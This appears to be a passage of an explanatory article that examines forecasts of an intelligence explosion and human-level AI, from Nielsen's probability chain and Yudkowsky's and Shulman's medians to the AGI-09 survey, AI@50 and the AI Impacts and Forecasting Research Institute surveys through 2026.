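That conclusion is only as reliable as the limits, and Nielsen's commenters found weaknesses in them. One pointed out that the result depends on the number of steps in the chain. For example, one could add a step between B and C requiring that the new machines take any interest in the physical world. Nielsen correctly answered that splitting a step can't change the probability of the whole, but the commenter was objecting to the habit of giving every uncertain step a range like 0.2 to 0.9. One extra step with that range lowers the bottom of the overall range from 0.2% to 0.04% without any new information about AI.

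Another commenter worried that the method would give respectable odds to anything people know little about, such as a teacup in orbit. Nielsen replied that he would give very low odds to a teapot orbiting Saturn, because he knows that few spacecraft have gone there and that engineers strictly control their weight. His limits for AI were wide because he had no comparable knowledge about intelligence, and they should narrow as that knowledge grows.

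The formula can also make the Singularity look less likely than it is, because it counts only one route. A third commenter noted that machines no smarter than people could still transform the world, since software can be copied at will and run faster than a brain. C could then happen without B. Chalmers allows that a machine well below human level might be able to start the loop, in which case B could happen without A. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that people underestimate the likelihood of outcomes that can come about in many ways, including the intelligence explosion. If there were three independent routes to human-level AI, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 66%.

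### Yudkowsky and Shulman, 45 years apart

In a 1996 article, Yudkowsky predicted a Singularity by 2021 on the basis of hardware trends. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky later marked the article "obsolete" and no longer endorsed either the estimate or the argument. The Institute's list gives his prediction as "by 2060" without citing a source. In a draft of a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky put his own median at about 2035 and that of Carl Shulman, another researcher on the subject, at about 2080.

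Yudkowsky's last two dates don't have to conflict, because someone whose median is 2035 also thinks an explosion by 2060 is more likely than not.

The gap between the two men is harder to explain. They agreed on much of the argument, and Yudkowsky was still trying to work out with Shulman where the 45 years came from. One possible reason is that their shared premises cover only what would happen after machines become good enough at designing AI. How long it will take to get there depends on how many ideas are missing and how fast researchers will find them, and there was very little evidence about either.

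The medians also exaggerate the disagreement. Suppose, for illustration, that each man thought the explosion had the same chance of beginning in every year from 2013 on, provided it hadn't begun already. Yudkowsky's median of 2035 then corresponds to a chance of about 3% a year and Shulman's median of 2080 to about 1%, a difference that could easily arise because neither man can measure the rate. Shulman would still give a 20% chance of an explosion by 2035, and Yudkowsky a 12% chance that it would not have come by 2080.

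Both men held very broad ranges, and neither believed he could time the event to within a decade. When a reader took 2035 for a calculated estimate and asked how it was derived, Yudkowsky considered deleting the two dates and stating only the gap between them. He thought the probability distribution mattered but that trying to time the explosion was largely a distraction. The reader objected that the date affected how Yudkowsky divided his effort between two organisations, so the reasoning deserved scrutiny. The objection seems right, because people who choose what to work on now based on what they expect later are relying on a distribution of dates, even if they never write it down.

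Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, lists the timing of an intelligence explosion among the things people would like to know but probably can't. He contrasts AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of uranium and graphite bricks in 1942. Fermi was able to calculate beforehand that the chain reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers because he understood how neutrons and uranium atoms behave. Nobody understands the possible designs for a mind in that way, so nobody can calculate which improvement to an AI will set off a self-sustaining process.

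Fermi's reactor also shows how much can depend on a detail. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who knew the reactor's past output but not about the delay could not have foreseen the difference. Yudkowsky hoped for answers to a less precise question, whether AI that improves itself would fizzle out, speed up gradually or explode.

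### Single years from Rattner and Schmidhuber

Chalmers stated a probability. Yudkowsky and Shulman had medians, but without exact ranges around them. Two technologists each became associated with a single year, with no stated level of confidence.

The Institute lists Justin Rattner, then Intel's chief technology officer, as expecting human and artificial intelligence to merge by 2048. That year appears to come from his keynote in August 2008, the year Intel turned 40, which he opened by proposing to look 40 years forward instead of back. In that future, he said, "many people think that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence". He then played a video of Kurzweil and added that the Singularity "might be only a few decades away".

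Headlines and news reports soon dropped Rattner's caution. A press release from Intel (2008) said in its headline that the gap between humans and machines would close by 2050, but quoted Rattner as saying only that "there is speculation" about machines overtaking people. iTnews' *Intel predicts AI within forty years* reported a flat prediction. The Register's *Intel CTO demos building blocks of shapeshifting robots* (2008) said it could take "as little as 50 years", which would be 2058.

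Rattner told Computerworld New Zealand that there was "no question in my mind" that human and machine intelligence would come together. He said the line between them might begin to blur as early as 2012. But he was much less sure that machines would equal people. ABC News' *Exit Brain, Enter Computer* (2009) quotes him as saying that, "assuming all kinds of advances and breakthroughs, it's not inconceivable" that they would. The columnist thought Rattner had hedged about six different ways. It would be a mistake to read 2048 as his median forecast for an intelligence explosion.

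Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has produced theoretical designs for self-improving programs, gave 2040 as the year of the Singularity in his keynote at the AGI-09 conference in March 2009. The Kurzweil Library's *The Future of Machine Intelligence* (2009) lists this date alongside Kurzweil's, 2045, but gives no probability for Schmidhuber's date and no definition of the Singularity he predicted.

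## What did the 2009 AGI conference survey find?

Three researchers surveyed 21 participants at the 2009 AGI conference, where Schmidhuber also gave his forecast. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with a person's breadth of ability rather than skill at one task. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2040. The survey is also often quoted for a 50% chance of superhuman AI by 2045, but that date depends on the answers of one or two people, and nine of the 21 apparently thought superhuman AI would never arrive.

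The questionnaire didn't ask about an intelligence explosion. Its closest milestone is superhuman AI.

### How the survey worked

Seth Baum, who later co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, ran the survey with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had helped start the AGI conferences, and Goertzel's father Ted, a sociologist. They published the highlights in the transhumanist magazine *h+* as *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), then the full study in an academic journal as *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011).

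Eleven of the respondents were academics: six PhD students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar. Three led research at independent AI organisations and three at information technology organisations. Two were researchers at large corporations, one was a senior administrator at a non-profit, and one was a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

Baum (2010), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, says he and his colleagues adapted the questionnaire from earlier expert elicitations, chiefly one about the effect of airborne particles on the climate. In an expert elicitation, researchers question a few specialists in detail and ask for probabilities as well as best guesses. The method is good for recording how sure each specialist is, but it isn't designed to measure what share of a profession holds a view, and a group of 21 would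 be too small to show this.

The respondents dated four milestones:

- A machine passes the Turing test by carrying on a conversation well enough to seem human.
- A machine solves problems as well as a pupil in the third grade, who is eight or nine years old.
- A machine does scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize.
- A machine goes beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence.

For each milestone, respondents gave a best guess and the years by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident that it would have happened. They answered once assuming existing funding levels and once assuming that AGI research received an extra $100 billion a year. Because of a misprint, some respondents saw $1 billion instead.

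Participants may also have had different versions of the Turing test in mind. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the researchers told those who asked to imagine a test lasting an hour, because a chatbot might get through five minutes by trickery. One respondent wrote in a blog post, also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), that he had always assumed the judges would know enough about psychiatry, the brain and AI to expose a lesser intelligence fairly quickly. That is a much harder test than an hour of ordinary conversation, and the ambiguity makes it difficult to decide whether the forecast for 2040 has already come true.

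Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the participants answered on paper and not anonymously, and that the response rate is unknown. The results would look too optimistic if the people who declined were more sceptical than those who took part, but nobody can check whether they were.

### The dates

| Milestone | Median 50% year | Best guesses without new funding, as readers counted them on the magazine's chart |
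|---|---|---|
| Third-grade schoolwork | 2030 | 8 of 21 in ten to twenty years |
| Turing test | 2040 | 9 in ten to twenty years, 15 by the 2040s |
| Nobel-quality science | 2045 | 7 by the 2020s |
| Superhuman AI | 2045, with massive new funding | 5 within 20 years, 11 by the 2040s, 9 "never" |

Müller and Bostrom report the first three medians, and the fourth comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list. For the Turing test, AI Impacts also reports that the median respondent saw a 10% chance by 2020 and a 90% chance by 2075.

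The three Turing test years may not match any one person's view, since the median respondent may have been a different person for each year. They show how unsure a typical respondent was, rather than how much respondents disagreed. Baum and colleagues report strong disagreement about both the timing and the order of the milestones.

AI Impacts treats each best guess as the year by which the probability reaches 50%. That fits most of the answers, but not those of Participant 17, who may have meant the single most likely year.

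The journal article says that most of the experts expected human-level AI within the coming decades. It adds that all the experts gave some chance that some milestones would be reached in that time, and the magazine version puts this chance at 10% or more. The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because a respondent who gave a 10% chance of AI doing third-grade schoolwork by 2040 and considered superhuman AI impossible would count towards it.

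The respondent who blogged about the survey was surprised that, by his reading of the chart, 42% of the group expected a machine to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years, but only 38% expected third-grade ability in the same period. With 21 respondents, that is a difference of one person. He suspected that too many attendees had been thinking of Eliza, a program from the mid-1960s that some users mistook for a human doctor. The medians, which also reflect the answers outside that period, put third-grade ability ten years before the Turing test. Even that gap could be due to a few respondents, because the median of 21 answers is the eleventh in order.

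### How firm is 2045?

The small number of respondents matters most for the forecasts of superhuman AI. Nader Elhefnawy (2010), in a blog post that shares the magazine article's title, counted eleven of the 21 respondents who expected it by the 2040s and nine who answered "never". Robert Geraci (2010), a scholar of religion who has studied the hopes people attach to AI, also found nine who thought it would never come, in *when will the computers get radically brilliant?*. According to *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a summary by destinyland on the technology news site Slashdot, five respondents expected superhuman AI within 20 years.

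According to these counts, five people expected it by about 2030, six more expected it by the 2040s, and nine didn't expect it ever to happen. The remaining person either gave a later date or didn't answer.

Eleven of the 21 answers were dates in the 2040s or earlier. If the answers are ordered from earliest to latest, with "never" last, the median is the eleventh answer, the latest of those dates. If one of those eleven respondents had answered "never" instead, the median would no longer fall in the 2040s, and if two had, it would be "never".

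Leaving out the nine respondents who said "never" would make the median more robust, because it would then fall in the middle of about a dozen dates. The median would still be no later than the 2040s, but it would ignore the sceptics.

The 2045 figure assumes massive new funding, but that condition probably makes little difference. In the magazine's chart of best guesses without new funding, eleven of 21 fall in the 2040s or earlier, so the median does too. AI Impacts reports that the extra money changed predictions by only a few years. Quoting 2045 without the condition is therefore unlikely to be far wrong about the date, though it would give quite the wrong idea of how firmly the group stood behind it.

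The Institute's other figure, a 90% chance by 2100, is even less reliable. Someone whose best guess is "never" has no year by which they think superhuman AI is 90% likely. If the same nine people would have kept that answer with more money available, at most twelve respondents had such a year, and the median of the whole group was the latest or second latest of those years. The year 2100 would then come from one of the most cautious people who expected superhuman AI, and it would not describe the group's usual confidence.

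The Institute also calls the milestone "superintelligence", but as the magazine describes it, it only requires AI to exceed the human level. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires more, so a respondent could have expected superhuman AI by 2045 and superintelligence in Bostrom's sense long afterwards.

Eleven of the 21 respondents (52%) expected superhuman AI by the 2040s. Even if they had been a random sample of AGI researchers, the sample was so small that the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 32% to 72%. The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference about building general AI, and AI Impacts thinks they were probably much more optimistic than other researchers.

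### Which milestone would come first?

The respondents agreed that superhuman AI would come last, or at the same time as another milestone. They disagreed about the order of the other three, which were finishing third grade, holding a conversation and winning a Nobel Prize. This surprised Goertzel and colleagues, since machines that developed as people do would reach the first two long before the third.

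Several respondents thought that science might be easier for a machine than conversation. To pass the Turing test, a machine smarter than people would have to hide its superiority and imitate human failings, such as irrationality and a wandering mind, that are useless for research. One respondent, a blogger, saw no compelling reason to spend time and money on that. If he was right, a machine could be doing excellent science for years before anyone built one that passed the test.

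Another respondent questioned whether passing a third-grade exam would show that a program was as intelligent as a third-grade child, since better language processing might be enough to pass. On this view, the school milestone could come first because it tests a narrower ability than its name suggests.

Goertzel and colleagues thought the disagreement reflected a "rich, multidimensional understanding of intelligence" and that AI might reach the milestones in several different orders. The respondents may also have interpreted the milestones differently. Someone who pictured an hour's chat with a member of the public would naturally expect AI to pass the Turing test earlier than someone who pictured a panel of psychiatrists and AI researchers.

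The disagreement makes it risky to infer the expected order of milestones from the medians. Nobel-quality science and superhuman AI both have a median of 2045, but the group did not necessarily expect them together. Suppose one person expects Nobel-quality science in 2025 and superhuman AI in 2045, a second expects both in 2045, and a third expects them in 2045 and 2075, respectively. Both medians are 2045, yet the median gap between the milestones is 20 years.

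### Would money bring the dates forward?

Most respondents thought that even $100 billion a year in funding would not make much difference. Many believed that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable and dedicated researchers, which money doesn't reliably produce. One respondent compared the problem to the evolution of tools, saying that AGI would be built with tools made with earlier tools, and that each generation would need time to mature even in a crash project.

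Several respondents thought that a large increase in funding would slow the field down because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration. One warned that well-funded fields become corrupt and suppress dissent. Others pointed to large projects that had followed a single approach and failed, such as the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which the Japanese government launched in the 1980s to build a new kind of intelligent computer. They favored modest grants for many groups with different ideas.

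Goertzel and colleagues considered these doubts very likely sincere, because the respondents stood to gain most from more funding. This argument is only partly convincing. A researcher at a small AGI group would gain from modest grants spread across many groups, which several respondents recommended, but could easily lose from a giant programme committed to someone else's approach.

The misprint also weakens the finding. If the respondents who read $1 billion would have moved their dates further for $100 billion, the combined answers understate the effect of the larger sum. That effect might still be small, since the combined answers include people who read the correct figure, and the overall change was only a few years.

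The blogging respondent called $100 billion a year "a little rich", but he still thought that money mattered a great deal. In his view, a well-designed project could almost certainly reach human-level AGI in ten years on a total of $2 billion to $4 billion. It would start by giving many teams $10 million to $30 million each, then shift funding towards those with the best results. He thought well under $500 million would be enough with the right people in charge. The main obstacle, he thought, was that a government would struggle to identify them.

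A strong majority of respondents favoured an integrative design, which combines several approaches, as the technical route to AGI. The questionnaire listed neural networks, probability theory, uncertain logic, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, mathematical theory and nonlinear dynamical systems. None of these won strong support from more than a few people, though probability theory did best. Goertzel was building an integrative system himself and had helped to found the conference, so it may have attracted people who shared his preference.

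A few respondents expected robotics to lead to AGI fairly soon, while the rest thought AGI probably didn't need a body. They agreed so little about what remained to be built that their dates can't have come from a common estimate of how long the work would take.

### The split on bad outcomes

The researchers also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the United States military or a for-profit company. The answers varied widely. Four respondents put the probability above 60% for every developer. Only four people gave the same figure for all three, and the others disagreed about which would be the most dangerous. Some were more afraid of the AGI itself, and others were more afraid of the people who would control it.

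These estimates are about a machine that can pass for human. The median respondent expected such a machine five years before the usual date for superhuman AI. At least four people therefore thought that disaster was more likely than not to follow from a machine that might be no smarter than a person. Others expected milder disruption. One predicted that within thirty years computers would do virtually all trained intellectual work "for pennies an hour" and that AGI would eliminate most well-paid jobs. Another imagined AGI giving everyone an early and pleasant retirement.

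### AI@50, Klein's poll and Geraci's objection

Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their results broadly agreed with two earlier polls. The first was held in 2006 at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years since the workshop that founded the field of AI. Attendees included all the living participants of the original workshop, other prominent researchers, graduate students and a few theorists. Most attendees did not work on AGI. Müller and Bostrom later obtained the vote counts from the organisers.

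| Earliest date | Machines simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | People understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 12 |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 15 |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 24 |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 44 |
| Never | 50 | 15 |
| Total | 123 | 110 |

The second poll was a 2007 online survey in which the futurist Bruce Klein asked only "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" He received 888 answers. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) puts the median between 2030 and 2050.

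Goertzel and colleagues concluded from the three sets of results that significant numbers of interested, informed people thought human-level AI was likely around the middle of the century, and plausibly sooner. Geraci called this conclusion "simply without merit". He pointed out that 41% of respondents at AI@50 had answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% "never", so 82% thought such machines were impossible or an indefinitely long way off. (The share was actually 81%, or 100 of 123 people.) He considered AI@50 the better guide because people who attend an AGI conference are the most likely to believe in AGI.

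Geraci had likewise found in his own research that few of the researchers he met worried about the question or expected such machines soon. A roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University had told him it was silly to expect anyone to understand or reproduce human thought within twenty years when nobody yet understood the nervous system of a lobster. This argument assumes that engineers need to understand the brain before they can match it, which a commenter on Geraci's post doubted.

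The AI@50 question was also unusually demanding. It echoes the proposal for the 1956 workshop, which conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. A machine could do Nobel-quality science, or start an intelligence explosion, without simulating every aspect of a human mind. When people at the same conference voted on how soon the brain's architecture would be understood well enough to simulate human thought, 46% answered within 50 years and only 14% "never". On a similar question about the basic steps of thought, 44 of 89 people answered within 50 years, including five who believed that researchers already understood enough. These two questions were about understanding thought rather than building a machine that simulates it, and different numbers of people voted each time. Still, many of the 41% who answered "never" to the original question seem to have objected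 to the word "every" more than to the possibility of thinking machines.

"More than 50 years" is also a broad answer. Counting from 2006, it covers any date after 2056, so it fit someone who expected human-level AI in 2060 as well as someone who expected it in 2500. Some of those 50 people may have expected it close to the middle of the century. But the question asked for the *earliest* date, which, taken literally, invited answers earlier than a best guess. That makes the large vote for "more than 50 years" stronger evidence that respondents thought human-level AI was far off.

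At AGI-09, 43% apparently thought superhuman AI would never come, close to the 41% at AI@50 who said "never" to full simulation. The two groups differed sharply over dates. Among those who thought the event possible, about eleven of twelve at AGI-09 expected it by the 2040s, but only 23 of 73 at AI@50 expected it within 50 years.

Geraci was therefore right that the AI@50 poll doesn't support the AGI-09 dates. The poll's median answer was "more than 50 years", well after the AGI researchers' dates of 2040 and 2045. The poll better supports a more modest claim by Goertzel and colleagues, that by 2009 the belief that human-level AI was "just around the corner" was no longer fringe. Almost a fifth of the voters at AI@50, a gathering of the field's founders and leading academics, thought that machines might simulate the whole of human intelligence within 50 years.

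Klein's poll agrees with the AGI-09 survey, but it is poor independent evidence. At the time, he worked for Novamente, Ben Goertzel's AI company, and for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). AI Impacts describes his respondents as "friends" of an unspecified kind. His sample of 888 is large enough to keep chance errors small, but its size doesn't correct for how he found respondents. Anders Sandberg (2011), who had just run a small survey at Oxford, found that his results fitted both Klein's and those from AGI-09. He suggested this was because people who answer such surveys "seem to have a fairly similar mental model".

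## What have other expert surveys found?

Since 1972, researchers have surveyed experts more than twenty times about when AI will reach human level. In the small polls of 2009 to 2013, the typical respondent gave it an even chance of happening by a year between 2035 and 2050. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, began surveying much larger numbers of published AI researchers in 2016. The year by which they gave human-level AI an even chance was 2061 in the first survey and hardly changed by 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round, in December 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports a later date of 2050 from the median expert on its panel, using a demanding definition and assuming that human-level AI arrives this century.

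Nearly all of these dates are for human-level AI, not for an intelligence explosion. The exceptions come from the AI Impacts surveys, with some follow-up questions about what would happen after human-level AI, and from an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews on when AI would be able to improve itself.

Most rows below come from AI Impacts' list of surveys. Some surveys asked for a date without a probability. Their medians are in the 50% column, marked "date only".

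| Year | Who answered | What they dated | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 AI and computer scientists | Intelligence at adult human level | | 2022 (date only) | |
| 2005 | 26 contributors to reports on converging technologies | Machines functionally equivalent to the brain | | 2085 (date only) | |
| 2006 | 123 voters at AI@50 | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | | After 2056 (date only) | |
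| 2009 | 21 participants at AGI-09 | Passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2011 | 35 participants at an Oxford conference | Substituting for people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| 2011 | 60 participants at AGI-11 | AGI, as each respondent defined it | | 2030–2049 (date only) | |
| 2011–12 | 37 AI and AGI researchers | Matching people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
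| 2012–13 | Four groups in Müller and Bostrom's poll | Doing most professions as well as a typical person | Early 2020s | 2040–2050 | 2065–2093 |
| 2016 | 352 authors from two machine learning conferences | Doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2025 | 2061 | |
| 2017 | 200 AI experts | Human-level AI | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| 2018 | 164 researchers from three AI conferences | Human-level AI | 2046 | 2074 | 2117 |
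| 2019 | 296 authors from two machine learning conferences | Human-level AI | 2039 | 2059 | 2119 |
| 2022 | 461 authors from the same two conferences | As in 2016 | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |
| 2023 | 1,714 authors from six conferences and journals | As in 2016 | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |
| 2024 | 1,580 authors from the same six | As in 2016 | | 2042 | |
| 2026 | The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Beating nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | | 2050, if before 2100 | |
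| 2026 | 103 researchers polled by Cybernews | Doing a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a trained person | | By 2031 (date only) | |

The surveys' definitions differ too much for the table to show a single trend. Only the four AI Impacts rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, repeat the same question. Among the surveys that asked experts for probabilities, Alexander Kruel's interviews of 2011–12 have the earliest 50% year, 2035. They also use one of the narrowest definitions, which covers only four technical fields, and Kruel told interviewees to assume favourable political and economic conditions. About half of his interviewees worked on AGI.

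### Small polls from 1972 to 2011

The British AI researcher Donald Michie ran the earliest survey on the list. Fewer than a third of his 67 respondents expected human-level AI by 1992, almost another third chose 2022, and the rest expected it later. AI Impacts points out that the median answer, 50 years away, was more distant than the medians of more recent surveys. That is true of the polls from 2009 to 2013 and of every AI Impacts round, but not of the 2005 survey. The distant median is evidence against the common belief that early AI researchers all thought success was close. However, the dates were widely spaced, so someone who chose 2022 may have had an earlier year in mind.

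In 2005, William Bainbridge surveyed 26 contributors to reports on how nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science might merge. They included a division director at the US National Science Foundation and people from a defence agency and a computer company's laboratory, but few worked in AI. Their median of 2085, the latest in the table, is for when the computing power and knowledge to build a brain-like machine will exist, not for when such a machine will be built. The sample was small and mostly from outside the field, so the survey mainly shows that well-informed scientists in 2005 didn't take human-level AI by mid-century for granted.

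Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec's reasoning about hardware, asked about past progress rather than future dates. From about 2012, he asked some ten AI experts how far their own subfield had moved towards human ability in the previous 20 years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. At a constant pace, such a field would take 200 to 400 years in total to reach human ability. Only one of the six experts who commented on the pace thought it was increasing.

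This method asks experts about something they have seen, which is an advantage. But the result depends on the pace staying constant, and "10% of the way to human ability" is hard to define. AI Impacts asked a much larger group similar questions in 2016 and, on a first look at the data, did not find such long waits.

The Oxford survey that Sandberg compared with AGI-09 took place at a machine intelligence conference in January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41% (*Machine Intelligence Survey*, 2011). They defined human-level machine intelligence as able to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. They asked respondents to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress.

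| | Earliest | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest, apart from "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% year | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% year | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% year | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

The middle half of the group placed the 50% year for human-level AI between 2040 and 2080. Two respondents implied that human-level AI was impossible, and three more put the chance of its ever arriving between 50% and 90%. They were much less divided on whether it was possible than the AGI-09 respondents, nine of whom, out of 21, apparently answered "never" for superhuman AI. But the Oxford respondents' median year for 90% confidence was 2150, far later than the AGI-09 median of 2075 for the Turing test.

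Part of this gap may come from the definition, since passing for human in conversation is easier than replacing people in nearly all mental work. The respondents' professions are a less likely cause, because philosophers, computer scientists, AI researchers and others at Oxford gave similar answers on most questions.

Sandberg and Bostrom also asked which milestone would make respondents expect human-level AI within five years. The answers included a simulated mouse, dog or monkey brain, a machine with the intelligence of a seven-year-old, and "an AI that is a human level AI researcher". The respondent who gave the last answer evidently thought automated AI research could come before human-level AI in general, but not long before.

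The paper advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt". The respondents selected themselves by attending, and some came in groups that probably shared a view.

Later that year, the writer James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed participants of the AGI-11 conference two questions, one of which asked when AGI, "however I define it", would be effectively implemented. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that 60 people answered, out of more than 200 registrations. Nearly half chose "before 2030", and nearly 90% chose some period before 2100. The median therefore falls in the next period on the form, 2030 to 2049, probably near its start. Many respondents complained about the limited options.

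### The AI Impacts surveys of published researchers

Conference polls reach people who already care about human-level AI. AI Impacts instead emails its survey to everyone who has recently published at leading AI conferences and journals, and most of these researchers work on narrower problems. Katja Grace has led all four rounds of the survey, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

Respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and consider whether the machines are feasible rather than whether anyone uses them. They also assume that science continues without major disruption.

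This standard is higher than what most people mean by human-level AI, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than humans as well as better. AI research may be automated well before machines meet it, so a respondent who answers 2042 might expect an intelligence explosion in the 2030s.

In the 2023 round, half of the participants gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such machines. The other half gave the probability that they would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts combined the answers in three steps:

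1. Fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, which gives that person's probability for every future year.
2. Average everyone's probabilities for each year to get one curve for the group.
3. Find the year in which the group's curve reaches 50%.

The result is the year by which the average of people's probabilities reaches 50%, though reports often incorrectly call it the median of their 50% years. If one person sees a 90% chance by 2047 and another sees a 10% chance, the average is 50% and their joint date is 2047, although neither of them thinks the chance by then is 50%.

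The procedure also makes the 90% years in the table unreliable. Half of the participants in 2023 gave no probability for any date more than 40 years ahead, so their contribution to the group's curve beyond 2063 depends on the shape AI Impacts assumed. The 90% year moved from 2288 to 2186, but this is weak evidence that researchers had become more confident about the far future.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the probability curve instead of only the 50% year. Researchers' combined answers to the question about tasks and a similar one about occupations give a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Quoting only "2047" hides how much probability the same researchers place on the next century.

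The first round, in 2016, surveyed researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) and ICML. It drew 352 responses, a rate of 21%, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. The 2022 round used the same two conferences and kept the questions as similar as practical. Its response rate was 17%, and 461 people gave dates for human-level AI. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first reported the 50% year as 2059, which AI Impacts later revised to 2060. The 50% year therefore barely changed between the rounds, and the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38.

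*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the survey. The 2,778 respondents were researchers from six conferences and journals, and the response rate was 15%. The combined forecast of the 1,714 who answered the question about human-level AI was a 50% chance of it by 2047.

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, says the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 50% year was 2042, but for the automation of every occupation it was 2098.

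The answers were 21 months old when published and predate every AI system released in 2025 or 2026. The survey team also thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less in the venues it recruits from. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, including more of them would have produced an earlier date.

The falling response rate is another reason for caution. In 2024, nine in ten of the people invited didn't reply. The team found in 2023 that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which makes a large imbalance in the sample less likely. But the team couldn't tell from this whether people who expect human-level AI soon are more willing to respond.

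### The 13-year jump

The forecast moved from 2060 to 2047 in fourteen months, the largest change between any two rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of the field, uses this change to illustrate how expert surveys have shifted. Researchers may have changed their minds, or AI Impacts may have asked different researchers.

The second possibility is real, because the 2023 round added four conferences and journals to the original two and had almost four times as many participants. But it probably explains little of the change. The 2024 round used the same six conferences and journals as 2023, and the date still moved five years earlier. There is also no obvious reason for the new groups to expect earlier dates. One of the added conferences was IJCAI, a broad AI conference that supplied some of the respondents to the 2018 survey, which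 has the latest 50% year of any survey in the table since 2005, apart from the undated "after 2056". This is weak evidence, because the 2018 survey worded its question differently. Comparing only NeurIPS and ICML authors before and after the expansion would be a cleaner test.

The pattern of the changes also suggests that researchers updated their views. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) reports that participants brought forward 21 of 32 shorter-term milestones. It says the expected year for an AI to write a bestselling novel moved from after 2050 to just before 2030, and the dates for other language tasks moved similarly. The dates for driving a truck and running a marathon moved only slightly. A sample that was simply more optimistic about AI would probably have moved those dates more.

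Felton suggests that excitement about chatbots caused the change in forecasts. The timing fits, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, both between the two rounds. Many researchers had expected some of what these models could do with language to take decades. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by asking respondents why they changed their dates, which is hard to do when each round surveys different people.

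The jump is also less dramatic when expressed as a probability. In 2022, the group gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points would put the chance by 2047 at about 33%, and the true figure was probably higher, because curves of this kind usually climb faster early on and then flatten. In 2023, the group put the chance by 2047 at 50%. The average researcher therefore raised it by perhaps 17 percentage points at most. That is a substantial change, but it moved the 50% date by as much as 13 years only because the curve is so flat around the middle of the century.

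For the same reason, the 50% year for occupations moved even further, from 2164 to 2116. This 48-year shift doesn't imply that researchers had changed their minds more about occupations than about tasks.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine predictions, repeatedly surveys a standing panel of AI experts. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked about AGI, defined strictly as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

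The median expert estimated an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

These years would be later without the condition that AGI arrives. For example, someone who sees an 80% chance of AGI this century, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050 overall (0.8 × 50%). The median answers to the two questions may come from different people, so this calculation is only a rough guide to the panel's view.

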